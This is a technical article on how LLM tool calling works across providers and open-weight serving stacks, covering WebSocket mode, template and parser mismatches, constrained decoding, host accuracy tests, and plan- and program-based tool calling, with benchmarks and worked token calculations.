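The format also ties developers more closely to one provider. No other company can decrypt the reasoning, and even OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 families can't use each other's reasoning. *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts*, a post on Google's forum, describes an application that stored messages in a provider-neutral format, which had no place for Google's signatures. OpenAI's own older format, Chat Completions, is also losing support, since it doesn't allow function calling with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

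A conversation can still move between providers because the questions, calls, results and answers are readable text, but the new model has to work without the old model's reasoning. Based on the retention tests above, losing that reasoning should do less harm in coding than in customer service.

### Hosted tools in practice

If the provider runs the tool, the reasoning can stay on the provider's servers during the call. In OpenAI's web search, for example, the sampling loop blocks until the server has put the search results into the context (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*).

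Besides the saved round trips, Coffey and Mital point out that a developer doesn't have to build a document search system from scratch. OpenAI hosts web search, file search, image generation and a code interpreter, and can also call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to AI applications.

In return, the developer gives up control over what happens between the call and the result. A harness that runs its own tools can refuse a call, correct its arguments, remove a secret from the result or shorten it. With a hosted tool, the developer has only the settings that the provider offers. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the response also leaves out the sources of a web search, the results of a file search and the output of executed code unless the developer requests them. An application that needs a record of what the model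 read should request all three.

Hosted tools also can't replace tools that depend on the user's own computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads and edits files there and runs tests on them, so its calls still have to leave OpenAI's servers.

### WebSocket mode

For such agents, OpenAI looked for ways to reduce overhead in the connection. Under ordinary HTTP, every request is independent, so the server has to validate it, load or receive the conversation, convert it to tokens and run safety checks, even if only one tool result is new.

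This overhead was less noticeable when models were slow. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 generated about 65 tokens per second, and OpenAI aimed for over 1,000 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on specialized hardware. If each step has 300 tokens and half a second of overhead, generation takes 4.6 seconds at 65 tokens per second and 0.3 seconds at 1,000, so the overhead rises from 10% of the total time to 63%.

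Improvements that began around November 2025 cut the time to the first token by close to 45%, but this wasn't enough for the new model. An engineer then built a prototype that treated local tools like hosted ones. It ran the whole task as one long response over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. After the model sampled a call, the sampling loop blocked and the server sent the call to the user's machine. The result came back over the same connection, and sampling resumed. Yu and Nathan call the design extremely effective because the server did its preparatory and closing work only once per task. But OpenAI decided not to release it in this form because developers would have had to rewrite their programs.

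The version that OpenAI released in February 2026 keeps the familiar requests. For each connection, the server holds these in memory:

- the previous response
- earlier inputs and outputs
- the tool definitions
- the conversation in token form

At each step the harness sends only the previous response's ID and the new items, usually tool results. The server converts only the new items to tokens and adds them to the stored sequence. Some safety classifiers also process only the new input, and the server can finish tasks such as billing while the next request is running.

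The stored state disappears when the connection closes, which happens after 60 minutes at the latest. If OpenAI has also saved the conversation, the harness can reconnect and continue from the ID. Otherwise OpenAI returns the error previous_response_not_found, and the harness has to send the full history. One connection can now run up to 16 responses at once.

| Source | Model | Tasks | Reduction in total time |
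|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | 20 or more tool calls | Up to about 40% |
| Cline | GPT-5.2-Codex | Few tool calls | About 15% |
| Cline | GPT-5.2-Codex | Complex, many files | About 39% |
| InfoQ | GPT-5.4 | About 9 to 16 tool calls on average | 29% |
| InfoQ | GPT-4o-mini | About 9 to 16 tool calls on average | 15% |

OpenAI's figure matches what companies reported from an early trial. Cline, which makes a coding agent, was the first to adopt the new mode, so its 39% may be one of those reports and not a separate confirmation. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* provides the independent measurement, from three coding tasks run three times each over both kinds of connection, with simulated tools that returned prepared results.

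With GPT-5.4, the average task took 28.9 seconds over WebSocket and 40.8 over HTTP, a saving of 11.9 seconds. But the first token of each step arrived only 0.14 seconds sooner, or 1.4 seconds over ten steps. Most of the saving must therefore have come after the first token or from a difference in the number of steps. The server also sent 29% less data to the harness in the WebSocket runs. A different connection shouldn't shorten what a model writes, but with so few runs, the model may have written less by chance.

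The harness sent 32 kilobytes per task instead of 176. This reduction is more reliable because it follows from the design, but it doesn't require a WebSocket. If OpenAI stores the conversation, a developer can also send only an ID and the new items over HTTP. The InfoQ test didn't include that case.

The percentage saved would be smaller with real tools. If the tools in the GPT-5.4 test had taken a minute per task in total, the same 11.9 seconds would have been 12% of the time instead of 29%. WebSocket mode helps most when a fast model makes many short calls, and hardly at all when an agent spends its time waiting for a test suite.

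## From 2025: what an open-weight model needs to call tools correctly

When a developer sends tool definitions to OpenAI or Anthropic, the company's servers format them for the model, find each call in the output and return it as a structured request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters, a tokenizer and usually a chat template. They or their hosting company have to supply the rest, including a parser for the model's calls, constrained decoding, suitable sampling settings, a way to return reasoning text, and the tools the model learned to use in training. A fault in any of these is easy to mistake for a weak model, because the server often reports no error.

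### Template and parser have to match

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured the effect of this match. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, on vLLM with 200 requests from the function-calling benchmark BFCL. They used two templates and two parsers. One template and one parser came from the Hermes configuration that Qwen's documentation gives for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The other template and parser were specific to the Coder model. The table shows how many calls the server recognized with each combination.

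| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

With the documented pair, 166 of the 200 responses contained a call in JSON, but the model had left out the tags that the Hermes parser searches for. The server reported no errors. On BFCL's simplest Python test, the model scored 0.00 with the documented pair and 0.96 with the dedicated one. Wang and Sang then extracted the calls from the original 100 responses to that test, and 92 passed the official check, so most of the model's calls had been correct before the parser was changed.

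Such a mismatch can hide more calls as models get larger. On coding problems with the documented pair, the parser missed no call-like responses in 100 from the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model, but misses rose to 80 in 100 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The server reported zero calls at every size. The same pair recognized 88 calls in 100 from the general 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so a configuration that suits one model can fail completely on a closely related one. *IntentKV* (2026) reports a similar problem with SGLang, whose GLM-4.5 parser could not read calls from the earlier GLM-4-9B-Chat. It estimates that an adapted parser would take 100 to 150 lines of code, plus template changes.

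The wrong parser also limits a model's practice with tools during training. When Wang and Sang replaced only the parser in a reinforcement learning run of 150 steps, the number of executed tool calls rose from 10 to 16,844. But the model trained with the correct parser then solved 427 of 542 new problems, compared with 430 for the model trained with the wrong one. This was a single run. Although the main test executed the model's code whether or not it made a tool call, a later test through ordinary function calling also found no gain.

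Different serving programs can handle the same request differently. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) used four serving programs to send a request with a tool definition to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model.

| Program | Default behavior with Phi-3 |
|---|---|
| Ollama | Rejects the request, because the model's template lacks a flag for tools |
| llama.cpp | Runs the model and returns text |
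| vLLM | Rejects the request until the operator enables tool calling and selects a parser |
| SGLang | Runs the model, but returns any call as text unless the operator selects a parser |

Their harness stored Ollama's rejections as ordinary messages from the model, so a simple count would have scored Phi-3 at 0% for tool use, although the model had never run.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a larger failure, with a model known for its tool use. Moonshot AI had published a test of 4,000 requests for companies that host its open-weight model Kimi K2. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, and all of them matched the tools' definitions. An engineer then ran the same test on vLLM 0.11.0 and got only 218 valid calls. The post traces the difference to three faults.

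The first fault was a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds it if the server passes the parameter `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passed only parameters that the template function explicitly declared. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through a catch-all argument, so vLLM dropped it and the prompt stopped after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot AI fixed the fault by declaring the parameter in the model's files.

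The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. A message that contains only a call has an empty string as its content. vLLM converted that string to a list containing one empty text item, because it stores all content in that form. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt before the earlier call. Moonshot AI changed the template to check for both types.

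The third fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2's format gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, made up of a fixed prefix, the tool's name and a number, and the parser found the name by splitting the ID at the period. If the history contains IDs from another system, such as `search:0`, the model may imitate them and generate `search:2`. The parser raised an error on such IDs because they have no period, and it discarded otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming every ID in the history before the model runs, and the company recommends that others do the same. Fixing the first two faults also made wrong IDs less common, because the model received cleaner prompts.

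After the fixes, 1,007 of the model's 1,325 calls were valid, 4.6 times as many valid calls as before. The post's prose gives 971, but 1,007 is the better figure because it appears in both the post's results table and Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the public page for the test.

The other 318 calls failed validation. Some of them named tools that weren't declared in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

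For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot AI replaced the text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM had its own version of this program and a matching parser ready on release day. vLLM's version treats text from users and tools as ordinary content, so a control token spelled out in a web page should not become a real one.

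### Constrained decoding

The Enforcer is a form of constrained decoding. The server derives a grammar from the tools in the request and uses it to decide which tokens may come next. For one weather tool, the grammar could be:

```
CALL = {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": STRING, "unit": UNIT}}
UNIT = "celsius" or "fahrenheit"
```

Suppose the model has generated everything up to the opening quotation mark of the unit. For each token y in the vocabulary, the server sets m(y) to 1 if the token can continue a valid call and to 0 if it can't. It then samples from

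p′(y) = p(y) · m(y) / Σⱼ p(j) · m(j)

With invented probabilities, and treating each unit as one token, the step looks like this:

| Next token | p | m | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| celsius | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 |
| fahrenheit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| metric | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The call will now be valid, but it may still be wrong. If the user asked for kelvin, the grammar has turned an error the harness could detect into one it can't. The city can be any string, so a misspelled name also passes.

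JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so the server has to keep track of which brackets are open. XGrammar, a library for constrained decoding, does this with a pushdown automaton, which vLLM describes as a collection of simpler state machines that can call one another. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM among the programs that use the library. A grammar also has to match each model's notation. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* documents ordinary JSON and separate styles for Qwen, MiniMax, DeepSeek, GLM, Cohere and Kimi K3.

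An assistant must also be free to answer without a tool. If the developer requires a call, vLLM applies the grammar throughout. If a call is optional, the model generates freely, and vLLM constrains its calls only when the developer has marked at least one tool as strict.

Strict mode can help a model choose the right tool. In Wang and Sang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to call a tool that runs its code, but on 22 of 100 problems it called the function that the problem had asked it to write. With strict mode, it made none of these wrong calls, and the number of problems it solved rose from 44 to 61.

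Forcing a call at every turn causes a different failure. Tang and Zheng forced calls from nine small models using Ollama's constrained output, and each model produced a valid call in all eight single-step trials. But in longer tasks, the weaker models could never stop. The smallest Qwen model had reached 869 turns in one task when the researchers ended the run.

A grammar that leaves out part of a model's normal output can also break the server. In July 2026, a user reported in the Hugging Face post *tool_choice* that requiring a tool call from GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24 led to errors or endless waits. The user attributed this to GLM-5.2 generating control tokens that the grammar had no rule for.

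These conflicts help explain why the feature took so long to spread. *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* describes how the cloud company Ubicloud kept its own modified copy of vLLM to get fully valid calls from Kimi and DeepSeek models, until version 0.31 added the necessary support. The share of Kimi K2.6's calls that were valid rose from 92% to 100% when Ubicloud switched to the new option, according to Blanco's *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling* (2026). The option is off by default because it breaks gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. In NVIDIA's serving software Dynamo, some parsers don't support such constraints. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Dynamo still accepts the request but generates without constraints, so an operator has to check the list of supported parsers.

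### gpt-oss and its undefined tools

A correct template, parser and grammar don't help much if the harness lacks the tools a model learned to use. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are the clearest examples.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained both models on a format called Harmony. Control tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header names its author and, for a tool call, the function that should receive it. The model writes each message in one of three channels:

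- **analysis** for reasoning
- **commentary** for tool calls, and for notes that tell the user about them
- **final** for the answer

If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model might first reason in the analysis channel that it needs the weather function. It then uses the commentary channel to tell the user that it will look up the weather and to send the function a JSON record.

Most harnesses use the Chat Completions format, which has no channels, so the serving software has to convert every message. In the Hugging Face thread about gpt-oss-120b, users found that the published template treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, so a note to the user would return to the model in the wrong channel. OpenAI acknowledged in the thread that its guide was also wrong about which token should end an earlier answer.

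*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examines why gpt-oss-120b had two very different scores on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had published 62.4%, while the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a general-purpose harness, gave 26%. In the leaderboard's logs, the model had called `apply_patch`, a tool the harness did not define, 860 times. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a file-editing tool of that name. When Mavrin added it to the harness, this type of failure disappeared.

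OpenAI had not published the full set of tools behind its scores, so Mavrin recovered the others from the model's behavior:

1. Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call. The most common was `container.exec`, which runs shell commands, at 4.8%.
2. The model then listed the tools it associated with `repo_browser`, a group that had appeared in the first step. It named more than 170.
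3. Mavrin compared this list with the model's actual calls. It had called `print_tree`, which lists a directory, 101 times, but never `delete_file`, although it mentioned that tool in 8.8% of its answers.
4. To find each tool's arguments, Mavrin asked the model to call the tool by name and recorded which arguments it supplied.

The third step matters because a model's description of its own training is unreliable. The model had made up most of the tool names and described arguments it never used. The tools that remained were `container.exec`, `apply_patch`, and three for listing directories, searching and opening files.

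The position of the definitions also mattered. When Mavrin put them in the developer's message, as OpenAI's guide recommends, the model didn't call the tools reliably. With definitions in the system message, 98.6% of requests to explore a project led to a `print_tree` call, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined.

Mavrin then built a harness that reads and writes Harmony tokens directly, and ran gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified and AIME 2025.

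| Test of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning effort | OpenAI (%) | Mavrin (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Medium | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | Medium | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

Without tools, OpenAI's figure for the AIME test at medium effort is 72.1%.

The close match makes it likely that OpenAI's scores are genuine and that the leaderboard's harness lowered the larger model's score. But the reproduction is by one author and covers only the 20-billion-parameter model, while the 860 failed calls and the 26% score come from the larger one. Mavrin did not test AIME at high effort, for which OpenAI reports 98.7%. In the high-effort SWE-bench runs, when an attempt overflowed the context, Mavrin's harness repeated it until the model gave a final answer, and it isn't clear whether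 OpenAI did the same. Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Other models lose points in an unfamiliar harness too. According to Mavrin, Devstral Small 2, from the French company Mistral, scores 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified in Mistral's own harness and 56.4% on the public leaderboard.

### Sampling settings and reasoning text

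A model's developer also recommends settings for drawing the next token. Temperature, T, divides the model's raw scores z before the software turns them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature favors the most likely tokens. A second setting, top-p, removes the least likely ones. With top-p at 0.95, the software samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

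When users complained of low scores with Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced many of the cases to wrong settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons, and checks that the harness has sent back the model's earlier reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, uses such recommended settings only as defaults because its customers want to choose their own.

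Chat Completions has no standard field for reasoning text, so each hosting company or serving program chose its own field name. In August 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Standardized Reasoning Content* found that vLLM and xAI used `reasoning_content`, Ollama used `thinking`, and Groq used `reasoning`. A harness written for one could therefore miss the reasoning from another.

Missing reasoning can corrupt the prompt. According to Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, some applications sent an explicit null value when an earlier message had no reasoning. The template for Kimi K2.5 turned this into the word "None" in the prompt, which made the model's tool calls less reliable. Fireworks now removes these null fields.

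Fireworks also found that about one request in a hundred ended while the model was still reasoning about which tool to call, because K2.5 had sampled an end token too early. The grammar could not prevent this because it took effect only at the start of the call, so Fireworks blocked control tokens during the reasoning as well. It still saw unstable output when the model combined reasoning with tool calls. Fireworks attributes this to the model, but it runs the servers and so has an interest in that explanation.

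### How much hosting companies differ

Many developers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. They can't easily tell whether the company has set it up correctly. Moonshot AI's test compares each company's version of Kimi K2 with the official one on two measures.

Trigger similarity measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. Precision is the share of the company's calls that fall on requests where the official model also made a call, and recall is the share of the official model's calls that the company's version matched. The score combines the two:

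F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In November 2025, vLLM's version of Kimi K2 made 1,325 tool calls and the official version made 1,274. Both made a call on 1,086 requests, so vLLM's precision was 82.0%, its recall 85.2% and its F1 83.6%. A perfect score isn't realistic because sampling is random. Even the official service averaged 84% when Moonshot AI ran it repeatedly, and the company accepts anything above 80% for this model.

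Schema accuracy is the share of calls whose arguments match the tool's definition. These are some of the results from the same month:

| Service | Trigger similarity | Calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% |
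| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

The two measures detect different faults. Every call from Groq's version was valid, but it called tools on the wrong requests too often. Together's version called tools at the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. A provider that does well with one model may also do worse with the next. DeepInfra's schema accuracy fell to 86.91% with Kimi K2 Thinking.

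Neither measure shows whether a call was useful. A search for the wrong person passes both if its arguments have the right form and the official model also made some call. Moonshot AI also competes with the companies it tests, although it has published the scoring program and half of the requests.

With Kimi K2.6, the company expanded the test to six checks. They include checks of the sampling settings and image input, a long mathematics test that can expose errors in the KV cache, and a full software task. All six take about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is too long for most customers to run before choosing a host.

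### Parser faults that remained in late 2026

Many of the remaining faults come from streaming, in which the server sends the model's output in pieces as it is generated. The parser therefore has to interpret incomplete text. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that open-source parsers could produce invalid calls when a single piece contained more than one token. The Laguna models' developers contributed corrected parsers to vLLM.

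*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of serving faults, describes one that corrupts parallel calls. Ollama numbered the calls in its stream correctly, but LiteLLM reset the number to zero for every piece of the stream. The arguments of several calls then ran together into one malformed string, and the server reported no error.

Parser faults can also account for most of a model's apparent failures. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that 22 of 36 test tasks failed with Kimi K2.6 running on Dynamo. It attributed 18 of the failures to the parser and the interface around it, and three to timeouts. In some of the failures, the call ended up in the reasoning text, where the harness did not check for calls. After corrections to Dynamo, only two tasks failed, both because the model asked for clarification instead of acting.

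NVIDIA's *Build Tool-Calling Parsers in Rust with AI Agents* (November 2026) covers the cases that still need care. A marker can be split between two pieces, or can appear inside an argument as ordinary text. If the model reaches its token limit halfway through a city name, constrained decoding can't help, because every token so far was valid. NVIDIA's parser handles such fragments by fixed rules and doesn't guess what the model would have written. If the model calls a tool that wasn't in the request, the parser passes the name on unchanged, because correcting it would hide what the model generated, and leaves the serving software to reject the call.

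### What open weights make possible

People found most of these faults because they could inspect the whole system. The engineer who tested Kimi K2 compared vLLM's prompts with correct ones, and Mavrin ran gpt-oss without any tools to see what it would call. A closed provider's customers can't do either, so if the model starts to call tools badly, they can only change their own requests or wait for the provider to fix it.

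Open weights also let developers retrain a model on their own tools and message format, which avoids the mismatch in gpt-oss. Developers can also change the serving software, as Ubicloud did, or replace the rule that generation stops at a call. Many developers lack the engineering skill and hardware for these options, so a closed model or a well-tested hosting company is easier for them.

The table applies to operators who run an open-weight model on their own servers. If a hosting company runs the model instead, it handles most of the operator's tasks, but the customer has to check its work.

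| Piece | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Provider | Model's developer publishes it, operator checks how the server applies it |
| Tool-call parser | Provider | Authors of the serving software or the operator, who must select the right one |
| Constrained decoding | Provider, sometimes at the customer's request | Operator, if the serving software supports it for that model |
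| Sampling settings | Provider sets defaults and limits | Operator, following the model developer's advice |
| Reasoning between calls | Provider stores or decrypts it, harness returns an ID or encrypted items | Harness stores and returns the text, template puts it in the prompt |
| Tools used in training | Provider hosts or documents them | Operator builds them, and may have to discover them first |
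| The customer's own tools | Customer | Operator |
| Finding and fixing faults | Provider | Operator, with help from the model's developer and other users |
| Retraining and changes to the serving software | Provider | Anyone with the skill and hardware |

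## From 2023: fewer interruptions through plans and programs

Parallel calls save round trips only when no call depends on another. If a call needs an earlier result, the model normally has to wait for it, read it and copy the relevant part into the new call. This copying is often mechanical, so ordinary software can do it if the model writes out the whole procedure first. For example, the model can write a procedure that looks up two companies' values and subtracts one from the other.

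### Plans with placeholders

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among a planner, a worker and a solver. The planner, a language model, writes all the steps before any tool runs. Each step has a label, such as #E1, that stands for its future result, and later steps can use the label in their arguments. For example, a plan might be to search Wikipedia for a person and store the page as #E1, then ask a second model for the age given in #E1. The worker runs the calls and replaces the labels with the results. The solver, also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

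The planner and the solver each run once, however many steps there are. ReAct runs its model at every step and sends the whole prompt again each time. If Q, C and S are the lengths of the question, the instructions and the handwritten examples, k steps of ReAct take this many input tokens:

k · (Q + C + S) + Σⱼ (k − j) · (Tⱼ + Aⱼ + Oⱼ)

The sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1, and T, A and O are the thought, action and observation of each step. With P for a step's plan and E for its result, ReWOO takes approximately

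2Q + 2C + S + Σⱼ (Pⱼ + Eⱼ)

Suppose the question and instructions total 300 tokens, the examples 1,200 and each step 200. Five steps then take 9,500 input tokens with ReAct and 2,800 with ReWOO. Prefix caching now avoids most of this repeated processing, but in 2023 the repetition accounted for a large part of the bill.

On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question against ReAct's 9,795, and its accuracy was 42.4% against 40.8%. Over six benchmarks, it used 64% fewer tokens on average and scored 4.4 points higher, even though it plans without seeing any results. Xu and colleagues read 100 failures of each method and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct did worse because an unhelpful result often sent it into a loop. GPT-3.5 without tools beat both methods on trivia questions, though, so part of ReWOO's lead came from being harmed less by tools that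 the model didn't need.

ReWOO's own failures came from wrong expectations. In the example above, the Wikipedia page may not give the person's age, and the plan has no step for that case. Planning ahead does not work in ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks. If the task is to put a vase in a safe and the vase's location is unknown, the plan has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room.

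Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, turned the plan into a graph so software can run independent steps at the same time. One of their example questions is how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches, $1 and $2, and a calculation, $3, that uses both results. A scheduler starts the searches together, puts their results into the calculation and runs it. The scheduler can also start the first search while the planner is still writing the rest of the plan.

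The system, LLMCompiler, was up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct and up to 6.7 times cheaper. Both maximums come from a film recommendation test that needs eight independent searches. On questions whose calls depend on one another, it took 16.7 seconds, compared with 19.3 for OpenAI's parallel calls and 35.9 for ReAct. When the next step depends on the results, LLMCompiler sends them back to the planner for a new plan, which interrupts generation again.

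### Python as the plan

Instructions such as "repeat this for every item" or "stop if the total is too high" are awkward to express in a graph of calls but easy in a programming language, and models have been trained on a great deal of code. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore has models write each action as Python. Its method, CodeAct, provides the tools as Python functions, so one action can call several of them, keep results in variables and use loops and conditions. The model receives whatever the code prints, including error messages, and can then write another action.

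The team wrote 82 tasks that usually require several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them with Python, 53.7% with calls in a fixed text format and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with Python and more than 7.5 with either of the other formats. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. But the best open-weight model solved only 13.4% of the tasks with Python and 15.9% with JSON, so a model had to be fairly capable to benefit from Python.

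### Programs that pause

CodeAct's functions ran in the same place as the code. Commercial services have an added difficulty because the model's program runs on the provider's servers, while most tools run on the developer's. Anthropic introduced a solution, programmatic tool calling, in November 2025. OpenAI released its own version on July 9, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and trained the GPT-5.6 models to use it.

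Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, a tutorial published by Anthropic, demonstrates the method on expense reports. A user asks which engineers spent more than $5,000 on travel in the third quarter. This is a shortened version of the kind of program Claude writes:

```
team = json.loads(await get_team_members({"department": "engineering"}))
for person in team:
    items = json.loads(await get_expenses({"employee_id": person["id"], "quarter": "Q3"}))
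    total = sum(i["amount"] for i in items
                if i["category"] == "travel" and i["status"] == "approved")
    if total > 5000:
        print(person["name"], total)
```

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how the service runs such a program:

1. The developer marks each tool that programs may call, using a field named `allowed_callers`.
2. Claude generates the program, and Anthropic starts it in a container, an isolated environment on its own servers.
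3. When the program reaches `get_team_members`, it pauses. The harness receives an ordinary tool call, with an extra field that identifies the program as the caller.
4. The harness runs the function and returns the result along with the container's ID.
5. The server passes the result to the program, which continues to the next call and pauses again.
6. When the program ends, the server adds its printed output to Claude's context, and Claude resumes generating.

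The list of employees and all their expense records stay in the program's variables. In Navid's log, the response with the request for the expense records shows zero input and output tokens because the model did not run between the first and second pauses.

*ProgAgent* (2026), which trains models to write such programs, gives the length of the context after T direct calls as

|s_T| = |s₀| + Σₜ (|aₜ| + |oₜ₊₁|)

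where s₀ is the starting context, a is a call and o is its result. With programs, a becomes the program and o only what it prints, so the sum has fewer terms and the results in it are usually much shorter.

OpenAI's service follows the same steps with different technology. A `program` item holds the code, `function_call` items carry the code's requests to the harness, and a `program_output` item holds the final result.

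| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | JavaScript |
| Where the program runs | Container that later requests can reuse | New isolated runtime for each program |
| Variables and files after the program ends | Available if the developer reuses the container | Gone |
| Tools connected by the provider through MCP | Direct calls only | Programs can call them |
| What enters the context | Printed output | Text or images that the program emits |

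### Twenty expense reports, both ways

Anthropic's guide uses a company with 20 employees as its example but gives no token counts for the comparison. Navid's test measures them for eight employees. When Claude called the tools directly, the expense records added about 48,800 tokens to the context, or 6,100 per employee, which is enough to estimate the total for 20 employees.

Assume that the context starts at 2,500 tokens, including the list of employees, and ignore the short calls themselves. If Claude looks up one employee at a time, it stops 20 times and runs 21 times in all, each time with 6,100 more tokens in its context:

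21 × 2,500 + 6,100 × (0 + 1 + … + 20) = 1,333,500 input tokens

If Claude makes all 20 calls in one turn, it stops once but still has to read every record. With a program, it first receives about 4,100 tokens, because the instructions for running code take up space, and about 4,800 after the program ends.

| Method | Interruptions of the model | Final context (tokens) | Input tokens over all model runs |
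|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call at a time | 20 | 124,500 | 1,333,500 |
| All direct calls in one turn | 1 | 124,500 | 127,000 |
| Program | 1 | About 4,800 | About 9,000 |

With prefix caching, the server processes only 124,500 new tokens in the first method, so a fair comparison of the computation is roughly 124,500 to 4,800. The program's advantage over parallel calls comes entirely from the records the model doesn't read. The harness may still have many calls to handle, since the loop above pauses once for the list and 20 times for the records. In Navid's test, Claude wrote a program that requested all the records together, so it paused only twice.

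In measurements for eight employees, including a check for special budgets, direct calls used a total of 110,473 tokens and programs used 15,919. The time hardly changed, at 35.4 seconds with direct calls and 34.9 with programs. Direct calling already made calls in parallel, so it ran the model only four times, compared with three times for programs.

The answers also differed. Both versions named the same three engineers, but direct calling put one engineer's travel at $6,753.62 and the program put it at $9,177.88. The amounts Claude listed in the direct version add up to its total, so it evidently overlooked $2,424.26 of expenses. This is one run of one example, but code is plainly better suited to picking out and adding up items in 50,000 tokens of records.

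Anthropic's post on code execution with MCP, also from November 2025, describes a related way to reduce token use. In one example, an agent downloads the transcript of a two-hour meeting and attaches it to a customer record. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript as a result and then copies it out as an argument, which adds about 50,000 tokens. A program can pass the transcript along in a variable instead, so the model doesn't have to read or copy it. Anthropic also presents tools as code files that the agent opens when it needs them. In one example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, mostly because the model no longer reads all the tool definitions first.

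### Where the next call needs judgment

The published results depend heavily on the kind of task:

| Source | Task | Effect of allowing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Anthropic | Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens, performance 11% better on average |
| Anthropic | Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20 to 40% fewer tokens |
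| Anthropic | Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost, same scores |
| OpenAI | Financial research by Rogo, a customer | 21% fewer input tokens, same quality |

These figures come from companies that sell the feature and from one of their customers, though Anthropic does include an unfavorable result from τ²-bench, where each turn needs only one or two calls, made in sequence. An agent might look up a booking, read it, and then have to decide whether the airline's rules allow a refund. A program can't make that decision for the model, so it has to end after the lookup, and the agent has written a script and started a container to make a single call.

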